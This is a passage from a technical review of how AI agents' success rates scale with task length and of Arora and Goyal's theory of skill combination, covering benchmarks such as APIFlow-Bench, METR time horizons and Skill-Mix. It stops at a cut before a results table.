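The largest error in the other direction comes from *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026). Its agents do office jobs by sending requests to simulated web services, for example renewing an expired password token and then fetching a meter reading. The researchers linked up to 20 subtasks into a chain and also tested each subtask alone. Across 19 models, the success rate on single subtasks was 93%.

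For chains of two subtasks, the product and the measured success rate were almost equal, at about 84%. For chains of 20, the product was 41.4%, but the models succeeded 74.4% of the time. GPT-5.5 averaged 94.9% on single subtasks, which implies about 35% for chains of 20, but it completed 72.7% of them. Wan and colleagues calculated the products separately for each model and each simulated environment, so the gap does not come from averaging strong models with weak ones.

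They give two possible explanations and cannot say how much each contributes. One is selective grading. A chain passes if the last subtask and the earlier results that later steps depend on are right, so an agent can skip much of the rest. Successful runs of the 20-part chains made a median of 14 tool calls, fewer than one per subtask. Agents therefore probably had to complete well under 20 parts, so the product rule with n = 20 would predict too low a success rate.

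The second explanation is that success on different subtasks is correlated, because a model that does well early in an environment tends to do well later too. The failures support this. Of 219 failed runs, 169 had done all the checked work correctly and then delivered a wrong or incomplete final answer, and 167 of those came from two environments. Failures would not cluster like this if they were equally likely at every step.

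The 74.4% success rate also depends on which environments are counted. Wan and colleagues left out two whose 20-part chains no model ever completed, because the instructions may have omitted something the grader required. With those two included, the success rate was 60.9%.

Recovery from mistakes could also raise success above the product, but it explains little here unless agents went back to repair earlier subtasks, because the scores for single subtasks already include any retries. There is little evidence on how well agents recover. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine the records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The error that led to failure typically entered after 18% of the run. In 72% of the runs, something later contradicted the error, but in most of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. An agent or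 a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. The study can't show how often agents recover, because runs with a successful recovery would not have been in the sample.

### When long tasks are not made of the short ones

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, conclude that success rates fall faster with task length than the product rule predicts. They tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. To apply the rule, they treated a medium task as two short ones and a long task as four. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so the rule predicts 33% for long tasks, but the model succeeded on 22.2%. Mistral Nemo succeeded on 53.5% of short tasks, so the rule predicts 29% for medium tasks, but the model succeeded on 12.1%.

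They give only these two examples, and their results for the other models look different. With the same exponents, eight of the ten models did better than the rule predicts on long tasks, where the average result was 50.5% and the average prediction was 46%. Six models did worse than predicted on medium tasks, one of them only marginally, and the average result was 59.8% against a prediction of 62%. So the results show no general pattern of faster decay.

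The exponents are guesses. Short tasks take a person up to five minutes and long ones between 30 minutes and two hours, so one could justify an exponent much larger than four, and the models would then score well above the rule's predictions. No single exponent would fit all the models. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, and Qwen3 30B scored similarly on short tasks (73.7% and 75.8%) but very differently on long ones (62.6% and 22.2%).

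The time a task takes a person is also a poor measure of how many steps an agent needs. Document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes may require only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length require 15 to 25. From the shortest tasks to the longest, a score that gives partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

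Khanal and colleagues attribute the faster decay to agents that persist in a mistake instead of recovering. Persistence cannot push success below what the product rule predicts, because the rule already assumes that agents never recover. The study's results are quite informative about which jobs agents can do, but they do not test the rule, because the short tasks are not parts of the long ones.

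### A constant failure rate per minute

Nobody has a list of the steps for most long tasks, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, uses minutes in place of steps. The data come from METR, a research organisation that had agents attempt 170 tasks, mostly in software, and also timed people on them. METR summarises each agent by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when the agent has a 50% chance of completing it. In 2025 METR found that the horizon of the best agents had been doubling about every seven months.

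Ord suggests that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task. With h for the 50% time horizon, its success rate on a task of t minutes is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the law of radioactive decay, and h is the agent's half-life. An hour of work carries the same risk whether it is divided into six ten-minute parts or sixty one-minute parts. The formula also explains how an agent can manage a one-day task but not a two-day task that consists of one day's work after another. If it has a 50% chance of getting through one day, it has a 25% chance of getting through both.

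The model implies that the 80% time horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the 80% horizon should be about 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considers close enough given the noise. Ord also plotted the model's decay curve over METR's results for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable constant.

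People did not follow the formula. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so their success rate at 12 hours should have been about 6%, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. The other explanation is that the figures combine people of different ability. The same problem can arise for an agent if some tasks are riskier per minute than others.

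### How mixing easy and hard tasks misleads

The product rule can underestimate success when per-step success rates are averaged over easy and hard tasks, such as sums without and with carrying. The effect grows with the length of the task. If half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a success rate of 0.99 per step, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.90, the average rate is 0.945. Using this average in the product rule gives too low a prediction for tasks with more than one step, even though every task obeys the rule exactly.

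| Steps | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks | Rule with the average of 0.945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 63% | 57% |
| 20 | 82% | 12% | 47% | 32% |
| 50 | 61% | 0.5% | 31% | 6% |

At 50 steps, the agent succeeds about five times as often as the rule predicts from the average per-step success rate of 0.945. It fails nearly all the hard tasks of that length, so almost all of its successes come from the easy ones, where its per-step success rate is higher than 0.945. The agent also seems to become more reliable as tasks get longer, because its apparent failure rate falls from 5.5% in the first step to about 1% per step beyond 50, although the rate is constant within each task.

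Mixing may also explain a discrepancy in Mittal's paper. It projects a 42% success rate on eight-step tasks from an average per-step reliability of 0.61, although 0.61⁸ is only 2%. Averaging separate curves for reliable and unreliable models could produce such a figure, but Mittal does not explain the calculation.

The newest dispute about METR's data concerns this effect. As Zhao recounts, Hamilton fitted curves in 2026 that allow the failure rate to rise or fall with the length of the task. In the best fits, the rate fell for the leading models and fell even faster for people. Ord then dropped the assumption of a constant rate and concluded that an agent's failure rate probably declines as a task goes on.

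Zhao proves that such curves cannot support this conclusion. Any success curve of the kind Hamilton fitted that suggests a falling rate could equally come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant rate, or even a rising one.

### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs can distinguish some of these possibilities. Two runs of a ten-step task contain as many steps as one run of a 20-step task. If the failure rate per step is constant within each task, the chance that both runs succeed should equal the success rate at 20 steps, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks. In the example above, both runs succeed on 82% of the easy tasks and 12% of the hard ones, or 47% overall, which matches the success rate at 20 steps.

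METR ran most of its tasks several times, and Zhao applied the test to two public releases of the results. For a typical leading model, the chance that two runs both succeeded matched the success rate on tasks only 1.3 times as long in the older release and 1.4 times as long in the newer one. With a constant failure rate, the matching tasks would be twice as long. Doubling a task's length therefore lowered these agents' success rate more than requiring them to complete the original task twice, whereas a declining failure rate would have lowered it less.

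The statistical support is uneven. When Zhao used only pairs of runs from different batches, to avoid shared disturbances, the results ruled out a constant rate for all five leading models in the older release and for three of five in the newer one. When Zhao kept only tasks that METR had timed people doing, and dropped those whose times it had estimated, the results from the newer release did not rule out a constant rate for any of the ten models.

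Interpreting the result as a failure rate that rises during a task also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao's experiments with calculations show that this can be false. METR's long tasks might be harder from the first minute, and evaluators can't distinguish this from a rising failure rate if they record only whether an agent finished. Zhao recommends that they also record whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints.

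Repeated runs can also help distinguish random slips from missing skills. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of cases all of a model's runs on a METR task had the same outcome, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. A model that slips at random should succeed on some attempts and fail on others. Consistent failure on one task and consistent success on another of the same length suggest that many failures come from a missing skill, as in the learning model of Okawa and colleagues, rather than from random slips.

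### Forecasts of untrained models

None of these studies used the product rule to forecast a jump in a model that did not yet exist. Son and colleagues came closest by extrapolating from smaller models to larger ones. But the larger models were already available, and the forecast treated each step separately instead of multiplying. It also failed at the final step, where the jump occurred.

Ord used the rule to make predictions about future models. If horizons keep doubling every seven months and the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon should reach any given length about one year after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon about four years after. The predicted improvement is gradual: at that pace, agents' success rate on a task of fixed length would take about two and a half years to rise from 10% to 90%, because their half-life has to become 22 times as long. The delays between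 horizons depend on the assumption of a constant failure rate, which Ord has since abandoned.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability on such tasks. The main obstacle for the product rule is that a step's success rate depends on the task around it. Predictions would require each step's success rate within the full task, and the experiments with paired questions and lengthened calculations show that testing the step alone does not reveal this.

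## The skill-text graph and its theorem on combinations of skills

Arora and Goyal's theory starts from a model's average error over all kinds of text, which scaling laws describe, and derives how evenly the errors must fall on skills and on combinations of skills. Unlike the product rule, it does not need a success rate for every part of a task. It also does not require a list of the skills or an explanation of how training produces them, but it does need strong assumptions about how texts draw on skills.

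### Texts, questions and competence

The theory divides a model's test text into short pieces. An unknown process, which Arora and Goyal call "nature", creates each piece by drawing k skills at random and writing text that a reader needs all k to understand. The skill-text graph therefore links each piece to k skills. The draws are independent, so how often irony occurs with unit conversion or with pronouns depends only on how common each skill is.

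Another unknown process adds multiple-choice questions that test whether the model has understood the text. For Winograd's sentence about the councilmen, the question could be "Who feared violence?", with the councilmen and the demonstrators as options. Arora and Goyal call these cloze questions, after a procedure for testing children's language. The model must choose the answer but doesn't have to predict the question.

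A text counts as an error if the model's loss on its questions is at least 1/2. With a single question, this means the model gives the right answer a probability of about 0.6 or less. If the average loss on the questions is δ, the share of texts that count as errors, θ, is at most 2δ, because a larger share would by itself push the average above δ. For example, if the average loss is 0.05, θ is at most 10%.

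Competence on a skill is the model's success rate on the questions in a random text that requires that skill. Competence on a k′-tuple is its success rate on texts that require all k′ skills. A text that requires five skills belongs to the tests of five single skills, ten pairs and ten triples, and a failure counts against all of them. A model may know what a councilman is and fail only because it does not see who has reason to fear violence, but its scores for both skills fall. Arora and Goyal doubt that there is a general way to attribute a failure to particular skills, and they treat these scores as lower limits on what the model can do.

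Under these definitions, no test covers a single skill by itself. Every text requires k skills, so a model's score for addition depends on how well it adds in texts that also require k − 1 other skills.

### Why an average is not enough

Suppose that the model fails on 10% of the texts. Since every text has k links, 10% of all links lead to texts it fails on, and the average skill has a 10% failure rate. We can infer little about most individual skills from this average. The model might fail on nearly every text that involves irony and on hardly any others.

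If errors were spread over texts at random, each skill with many texts would have an error rate close to 10%. But the model has learned from similar texts, so which texts it gets wrong may depend on the skills they involve. Arora and Goyal regard this as the main mathematical difficulty. They assume only how many texts are errors, not which ones, and look for a limit that holds even if an adversary picks the errors to do the most damage.

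Averaging gives a weak limit of this kind. If more than 20% of the skills had errors in more than half of their texts, the average error rate would exceed 10%. So at least 80% of the skills have errors in at most half of their texts.

The random links allow a better limit. An adversary who wants to lower the model's score for addition has to pick texts that need addition, but with k = 8 each of these texts also has random links to seven other skills, so most of the damage falls on skills the adversary was not targeting.

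### The theorem and its proof by counting

The theorem has two adjustable numbers. The share of skills that may be exceptions is α (alpha), and β (beta) is how many times the average error share the remaining skills may have. β is larger than 1, and αβ is smaller than 1. Suppose that

D(αβ ‖ α) > H(θ) / (kθ)

Then, with probability close to 1 over the random drawing of skills for texts, at least a fraction 1 − α of the skills have errors in at most a fraction βθ of their texts, no matter which texts contain the errors.

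H is the binary entropy, H(θ) = θ log(1/θ) + (1 − θ) log(1/(1 − θ)). D is the relative entropy, D(x ‖ α) = x log(x/α) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − α)), which is zero when x equals α and grows as they move apart. Both use base-2 logarithms. Arora and Goyal write the condition as one longer, equivalent expression.

The proof counts every combination of texts and skills that could make the theorem fail. Suppose there are a million texts and 10,000 skills, with k = 8 skills per text, and an adversary marks 100,000 texts as errors to harm 2,000 of the skills. The marked texts have 800,000 links to skills, and a fifth of these are expected to lead to the targeted 2,000. A combination of marked texts and targeted skills is bad if at least 62% of the links lead to those skills, which is 3.1 times the expected number.

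For any one choice of texts and skills fixed in advance, the probability of this is about 2 to the power −800,000 × D(0.62 ‖ 0.2), or 2^(−483,000). But the adversary can choose after seeing the graph, and there are about 2^(469,000) ways to mark 100,000 texts and 2^(7,200) ways to target 2,000 skills. Multiplying the three numbers gives the expected number of choices that succeed, about 2^(−6,900), so there is almost certainly no such choice.

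The theorem for these numbers follows. Each skill has about 800 links. If 2,000 skills each had errors in more than 31% of their texts, they would receive more than 496,000 of the 800,000 links from marked texts. That is 62%, so they would form a bad combination. The general condition compares the same exponents. The adversary's choice of which texts to mark contributes H(θ) per text, and the improbability of a bad outcome contributes kθ times D. The choice of skills adds little as long as texts greatly outnumber skills.

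With α = 0.2, the condition gives the following limits for at least 80% of the skills.

| Skills per text (k) | Limit if 10% of all texts are errors | Limit if 5% are errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 40% | 21% |
| 8 | 31% | 16% |
| 16 | 24% | 13% |

For k = 2, no value of β meets the condition, and the figures are those from simple averaging.

Arora and Goyal conclude from the effect of k that complex text, such as college reading, should teach skills better than primary-school text if the loss falls equally fast on both. They know of no study that has tested this. The theorem gives limited support for it, because the average error share is the same in every row of a column. A larger k rules out a very uneven distribution of errors but does not improve the model's average performance.

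The limit on unevenness also explains, in this theory, why many abilities seem to emerge at about the same time. The lecture slides *Emergent behaviors in LLMs and our current understanding* (Chen and Arora, 2024) describe competence in individual skills as rising roughly together. As the error share falls, no large group of skills can lag far behind, but a small group can, because the theorem does not restrict the exceptions.

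The theorem still holds when some skills are more common than others, but 1 − α then refers to the frequency-weighted share of skills. Arora and Goyal infer that tuples of common skills will tend to emerge sooner. This prediction is loose, because the theorem allows the rare skills to all be among the exceptions but doesn't require it.

### From single skills to pairs and larger tuples

Arora and Goyal extend the theorem to combinations by treating each combination as a single skill. For pairs, they divide the texts at random into groups of two and join the texts in each group. Each joined text draws on 2k random skills, which can be grouped into k random pairs. A joined text counts as an error if the model makes an error in either half, so the share of joined texts with errors is at most 2θ.

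Suppose the model grows until its excess loss halves. If the error rate on the questions follows the excess loss, the limit on θ also halves, and the share of joined texts with errors is at most the earlier share for single texts. The theorem's condition depends only on k and this share, neither of which has changed, so the larger model has the same guarantee for pairs of skills as the smaller one had for single skills.

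The same argument applies to groups of any size k′. If the excess loss falls by a factor of k′, the guarantee for k′-tuples matches the earlier one for single skills. For example, with k = 8 and errors in 10% of texts, at least 80% of skills have errors in at most about 31% of their texts. When the excess loss halves, this 31% limit applies to at least 80% of pairs, and the limit for single skills falls to 16%. When the excess loss halves again, the 31% limit applies to at least 80% of quadruples.

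In the version of the Chinchilla law that Arora and Goyal use, increasing the parameters tenfold divides one part of the excess loss by 2.2, and increasing the data tenfold divides the other part by 1.9. They round this to a halving. The theory's main prediction, as Chen and Arora state it, is therefore that the number of skills a model can combine doubles with every tenfold increase in both model size and data. Since training computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, each doubling takes about a hundred times more computation.

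The rounding matters over several steps. Three doublings turn single skills into 8-tuples. But with Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted constants, the excess loss falls by a factor of about 12 between 1 billion and 1 trillion parameters, so the same argument would give 12-tuples.

Under the product rule, too, halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the number of steps a model can complete. The corollary does not require independent errors, because it adds the error shares of the joined texts as if the errors never coincided. A model that combined twice as many skills after its error rate halved would fit both theories, so this result would not show which is right.

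### Combinations absent from the training data

The number of possible tuples grows much faster than any collection of texts. Arora and Goyal use this to argue against the view that language models only repeat patterns from their training data, a view that Emily Bender and colleagues expressed in 2021 with the phrase "stochastic parrots".

In the paper's example, there are 10,000 skills, and a model trained on 10^10 tokens is good at individual ones. A larger model trained on 10^13 tokens should be about as good at 8-tuples, because the corollary doubles the tuple size with each tenfold increase in scale, and there are three such increases. The passage that introduces the example relates the orders of magnitude to the tuple size itself instead of to the number of doublings, but the 8-tuple result follows the corollary.

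There are about 2.5 × 10^27 different sets of eight skills. Even if a new text began at each of the 10^13 training tokens and every text required 16 skills, which make 12,870 sets of eight, the training data would contain at most 1.3 × 10^17 of the sets, or one in about 19 billion. A model that was competent on even a tenth of all sets of eight would therefore be competent on a vast number that were absent from its training data.

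The argument works only if there are too many skill combinations for the training data to cover. Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* (2024) gives about a trillion combinations of four skills drawn from 1,000, but this counts different orders of the same four skills separately. Ignoring order, there are 41 billion. If the same 10^13 tokens formed texts of 100 tokens with eight random skills each, each combination would appear about 170 times on average, so a model could have seen practically all of them.

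Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at Microsoft Research, told Quanta Magazine that a model that could combine any four of a thousand skills "must be doing generalization". The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called the work the most rigorous demonstration he had seen that GPT-4 is much more than a stochastic parrot. Both reactions rest on the theory and on tests of real models. Counting the combinations shows only that broad competence on them would require generalization. The theory relies on its premises to determine whether a model has that competence.

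### Whether the questions track the excess loss

Arora and Goyal assume that a model's average loss on the questions stays within a small factor, such as 1.1, of its excess loss in predicting text. They need this assumption to infer anything about skills from a scaling law.

They support this assumption with a theorem. If the model's excess loss at some position in a text is ε, there is a question with two possible answers that the model gets wrong with probability at most √(2ε). The question is an artificial one, namely whether the next word is in one long list or another, with the lists chosen to make the model's predictions differ as much as possible from those of human readers. The theorem is also too weak to prove the corollary, because halving ε lowers √(2ε) by only 29%. If the share of errors fell at that rate, the excess loss would have to fall to a quarter of its value to double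 the tuple size. Halving it is enough in the corollary because the share of errors is assumed to fall in proportion to the excess loss.

Performance on ordinary benchmarks often does not follow the loss this simply. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement with falling loss on only 18, or 39%. On the other 28, performance got worse, went up and down, was noisy, showed no trend or improved abruptly. Du and colleagues' results on exam and word-problem sets are also hard to reconcile with errors that shrink in proportion to excess loss, because models scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2.

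Two other papers, by contrast, defend a close link between loss and ability. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) reports that when two training setups reach similar losses on the same training data, they also have similar losses on many test tasks. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) rely on this result to claim more generally that models with equal loss on the same data have equal capabilities, even if one cannot know in advance what those capabilities will be.

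Arora and Goyal need errors on their questions to be roughly proportional to the excess loss, and this reply does not establish that. Even if models with equal loss have equal ability, performance on a task could be a function of loss that is flat at first and steep later.

The link between loss and performance has exceptions. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, a training setting that keeps the parameters small. Some had similar losses but performed differently on later tasks, and sometimes the model with the lower loss did worse. In experiments with artificial languages and machine-written text, *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found that larger models' internal representations were more useful than those of smaller models with the same loss, improving accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points. Arora and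 Goyal acknowledge that models with equal loss can differ somewhat. Modest differences would matter little to their theory, which describes the effects of large changes in scale.

A defender of the theory can also point out that its questions come from ordinary text, not from benchmarks, and that the unknown process may even tailor them to the model under test. The irregular benchmarks then don't count against the premise, but the premise becomes very hard to test because nobody can write out the questions. Relying on such questions also limits what the theorem can predict, because a model that does well on the theory's questions about addition may still do badly on a particular arithmetic test.

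### Whether skills mix at random

The proof depends on the links between texts and skills being random. If skills came in fixed groups of eight that always occurred together, each text's eight links would all lead to one group, and the graph would behave as if k were 1. An adversary could then concentrate the errors on a few groups, and only the weak bound from averaging would remain.

Real texts lie between these extremes. A recipe is likely to require understanding units and instructions, and unlikely to require interpreting a statute. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* that certain skills frequently occur together, and that complex combinations have a long-tailed distribution in which a few are common and most are rare. They grouped skills by how often they appeared in the same instruction and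 used the groups to write 4,000 coherent training examples. After training on these examples, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 36.3 on a test of complex instructions, compared with 30.8 after training on the same number of examples with randomly paired skills. They attribute the difference partly to incoherent instructions among the random pairs. This suggests that sensible combinations are a special subset, although the study used chatbot instructions rather than the general text from which models first learn.

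Skills can also depend on each other during learning. *Skill-it!* (2023) maps which skills help a model learn others, and the results vary greatly with what counts as a skill. Only 3.9% of the possible links were present when the skills were the sources in a collection of legal texts, compared with 97.4% when they were the types of instruction in a chatbot dataset. An order of learning does not contradict the theorem, which allows any pattern of errors. The theorem's premise fails only if the texts combine skills in a regular way, for instance if nearly every text that needs an advanced skill also needs its prerequisites.

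Arora and Goyal relax the premise of random mixing by requiring it only within each of several clusters of text, such as everyday writing, finance and science. The theorem then holds within each cluster. But scaling laws describe only the total loss, so the theory cannot predict how fast a given cluster improves. It also gives no guarantee for combinations of skills from different clusters, which would be the most striking new combinations.

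Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the assumptions are "not crazy by any means". They seem reasonable as a first approximation to everyday text. But the count of unseen combinations requires them to hold well beyond everyday text, because it includes every possible set of skills, however odd.

### Where the generalization comes from

If the skills in each text are drawn at random from a long list, almost every new text involves a combination of skills that was not in the training data. A low loss on new text therefore means that the model can handle unseen combinations. The theorem shows that the model's errors cannot be too concentrated, but it does not explain why the model generalizes, which is assumed through the scaling law. Arora and Goyal acknowledge this and describe the law as a measure of a "powerful inductive bias", the tendency of a trained network to extend patterns correctly.

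One may object that the argument assumes its conclusion. The fall in loss is observed rather than assumed, because researchers have measured scaling laws on text that the models had not seen. But those measurements do not show how often that text combined skills in new ways. If real texts mostly reuse familiar combinations, a model could achieve a low loss on new text without being able to handle unfamiliar ones.

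For example, 99% of new texts might use combinations that are common in the training data, and 1% might use rare ones. A model that understood all the common combinations and none of the rare ones would err on only 1% of texts, even though the rare ones could make up nearly all possible tuples. The theorem allows this when frequencies are unequal, because its guarantee then weights tuples by how often they occur. The conclusion that models master most unseen combinations therefore requires random mixing and a scaling law that holds for randomly mixed text. The usual measurements of loss do not establish either.

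### Joined texts need not combine skills

Another problem is that the corollary's method of joining texts can give a model credit for a pair of skills it didn't have to combine. For example, the text about Ann's 42 euros involves addition, and the one about Tom, who was delighted to miss his train, involves irony. Joined together, they count as a text for that pair, and a model gets credit if it correctly answers a question about each half, using one skill after the other.

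Few people would call this a new ability. A composite skill ordinarily requires its parts to interact, as when a reader has to notice that a number in a sarcastic remark is not meant literally before adding it to another. In the experiments on paired maths questions, models often failed to make this kind of connection even when they could do each part. *Skill-Mix* (2023), which introduces a test of whether models can combine several named skills in a short text, notes that the theory never had to specify what combining skills means. This makes the theory very general, but it also allows the corollary's guarantee to hold without any interaction between skills.

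In one version of their paper, Arora and Goyal include a small experiment with the same limitation. They took a network pretrained on images and used it to train a classifier on 1,000 images, each containing four handwritten digits but labeled with only one of them. The classifier's four most probable labels matched all four digits in about 92% of new images, so it had learned more than the training labels directly specified. But each digit can be recognized independently of the others, and there are only 210 sets of four different digits, most of which would occur among 1,000 random images.

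Joining is unnecessary for tuples small enough to fit into one text. With k = 8, every text contains 28 pairs of skills. If 5% of texts contain errors, so do the texts behind 5% of pair occurrences, and under uniform mixing the average pair has the same error share as the average skill. By averaging, at least 80% of pairs then have errors in at most 25% of their texts. The corollary gives a weaker bound of 31% at the same loss.

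The delay between single skills and pairs in the corollary therefore comes from joining texts. Nothing in the theory makes pairs harder, because every text that tests a single skill already requires seven others. If the premises hold, a model should handle pairs within ordinary texts about as well as single skills, on average and at the same scale. For tuples larger than k, no single text requires all the skills, and competence means only that the model answers questions on several texts correctly.

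### A lower bound that improves gradually

Nothing in the theorem produces a sudden jump. With k = 8 and α = 0.2, the limit on errors falls smoothly from 56% to 31% to 16% as the share of texts with errors falls from 20% to 10% to 5%. The limits for tuples follow the same curve at lower losses. Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence" because they think most abilities improve gradually and look sudden only when researchers plot scale logarithmically.

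Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, confirm that this kind of emergence has no sharp transition. Instead, the model's error rate stays below a chosen level for increasingly large tuples. Liao, Chang and Hong (2024), in *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners*, had to add a learning process to the skill-text graph to get a true threshold.

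The theorem also does not predict the parameter count or amount of data at which an ability appears. That would require knowing k for real text and exactly how excess loss relates to errors on the questions. The doubling rule avoids this difficulty by predicting only the ratio between two scales.

Even the ratio holds only for a guaranteed minimum. A small model that could already combine eight skills would not violate the theorem, and the theorem can never show that an ability is absent. It can therefore explain why a large model should be competent at combinations, but not why a small one fails at them, and an emergent ability involves both. Chen and Arora note that actual competence could exceed the minimum, yet they present the doubling as a prediction about real models. That prediction requires real models to stay a fairly constant distance above the minimum as they grow, and the theory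 gives no reason why they should.

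## Whether real language models combine skills as the theory says

There are three separate questions: whether a model can combine skills in ways that never occurred in its training data, how many skills it can combine at a given scale, and when during training a combination appears. Tests in which models write short texts or transform digits provide evidence about new combinations, and a study of partly trained models provides evidence about timing. Nobody seems to have directly tested the doubling rule, Arora and Goyal's prediction that a model can combine twice as many skills after each tenfold increase in size and data.

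### Writing short texts to order

*Skill-Mix* uses a list of 101 language skills, each with an entry or listing on Wikipedia. They include metaphor, the red herring (an irrelevant point that distracts from a question) and modus ponens (concluding Q from "if P then Q" and P). For each question, the researchers drew k skills at random, along with one of 100 uncommon topics such as sewing or beekeeping. The model had to illustrate all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences on the topic, so at least one sentence usually had to illustrate two skills.

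One question that combined four skills (k = 4) required a text about duelling that used a metaphor, a self-serving bias, everyday physics and a statistical syllogism, which applies what is true of most cases to a single case. GPT-4 wrote as a duellist whose victory was "as certain as an object's fall to the ground" and who could lose only because of an uneven battlefield. The researchers took more than seven minutes on average to answer four-skill questions themselves.

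A second language model graded the answers. It gave one point for each skill the answer used and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the required length. Each model answered every question three times and passed if at least one answer earned full marks. In the strictest version, an answer got no point for a skill it mentioned by name, and the researchers left out 17 skills common in ordinary text. The table gives the percentage of questions passed in 2023, with GPT-4 as the grader.

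| Model | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | 5 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 22 | 5 | 2 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion | 28 | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | – |
| GPT-4 | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |
| GPT-4, strictest version | 95 | 66 | 48 | 12 | 8 |

GPT-4's lead is too large to be an accident of grading, but the exact percentages are uncertain. They count the best of three answers, which makes passing easier. If the three attempts were independent, 12% would correspond to about 4% for a single answer. The choice of grader matters even more. When LLaMA-2-70B graded its own answers, it passed 47% of questions with three skills instead of 2%. Human grading does not resolve the uncertainty. Five researchers graded a few of GPT-4's answers, and they disagreed with each other about as much as their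 average differed from the machines' grades. They were also less likely than the machines to judge that an answer made sense.

### Whether GPT-4 could have copied its answers

The researchers used these scores to argue that GPT-4 was combining skills in new ways. They imagined a model that can only reproduce passages from its training data, but can find any passage it needs. Such a model would pass only on combinations of skills and topic that already occur somewhere in the data. If skills and topics occur independently of each other, the share of combinations that do occur is at most

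p_s^k × p_t × L

Here p_s is the frequency of an average skill in short passages, p_t is the frequency of an average topic, and L is the number of sentences in the data. The researchers estimated all three from RedPajama, a public collection of 1.2 trillion tokens. With common skills removed, an average skill occurred in at most 1.44% of passages and an average topic in at most 0.22%. The data contained at most 50 billion sentences. Copying could therefore account for at most 7% of combinations at k = 5 and 0.1% at k = 6. GPT-4 passed 12% at k = 5 and 8% at k = 6. At k = 4 the formula gives nearly five passages for every combination, so this does not rule out copying.

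The researchers wanted at least a third of the successes to be new, which requires a score above 1.5 times the limit, or about 10% at k = 5. GPT-4 scored 12%, only slightly higher. This score also seems to be based on only those of the original 100 questions that contained no common skill. There should be about 39 of these at k = 5, so GPT-4 probably passed about five, and one or two fewer passes would have put it below the required score. At k = 6 the margin is much wider, and even two or three passes would be very unlikely if copying could succeed only once in a thousand questions.

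However, the limits depend on several assumptions. The researchers measured the frequencies in passages of three sentences, but an answer can have four sentences at k = 5 and five at k = 6, which leaves room for more skills. If the frequencies grow in proportion to length, the limit rises to 38% at k = 5 and 3.5% at k = 6, and GPT-4 exceeds only the k = 6 limit.

OpenAI has not said what was in GPT-4's training data, which may have been far larger than RedPajama. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) put the k = 5 limit at 11% for 2 trillion tokens, just below GPT-4's score. With 10 trillion tokens and the adjustment for length, the k = 6 limit would be 29%, well above GPT-4's 8%.

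The assumption that skills occur independently is also questionable. Suppose all the skills occur only in 40% of passages, such as essays and fiction. Each skill would then be 2.5 times as common in those passages as in the whole text, and passages with six given skills would be about 100 times as common overall as independence predicts. This alone would raise the original limit at k = 6 to about 10%. The researchers checked independence only for pairs of skills. Pairs would be 2.5 times as common as expected in this example, so the check should have revealed the concentration, but only if it covered enough text, because a given pair occurs in about two of every 10,000 passages.

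The paper therefore overstates the calculation by calling it a "guarantee". But the calculation also makes copying seem much easier than it probably is, because it assumes that a model can find any one of 50 billion sentences on demand and recognise that it illustrates five unnamed skills. No language model is known to do this, so GPT-4 very probably did produce new combinations.

*Skill-Mix* demands less combining than one might expect, because a writer can often satisfy several requirements separately, for instance by adding a red herring to the end of a finished metaphor. The limit on the number of sentences discourages this but does not prevent it. *Skill-Mix* also tests whether a model can write a text that uses the skills, while Arora and Goyal's theorem is about answering questions on texts that someone else has written.

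### Training on small combinations

Experimenters can get around the uncertainty about training data by choosing some of the data themselves. Zhao and colleagues did this by fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They had GPT-4 write answers to Skill-Mix questions and kept 13,957 that earned full marks, each using one, two or three skills. The texts with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical ones, so the other 48 skills, which included logic, common sense and reasoning about other people's minds, appeared only one at a time.

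They then tested two models on combinations of these 48 skills, using topics that were also new. The table shows the percentage of questions passed.

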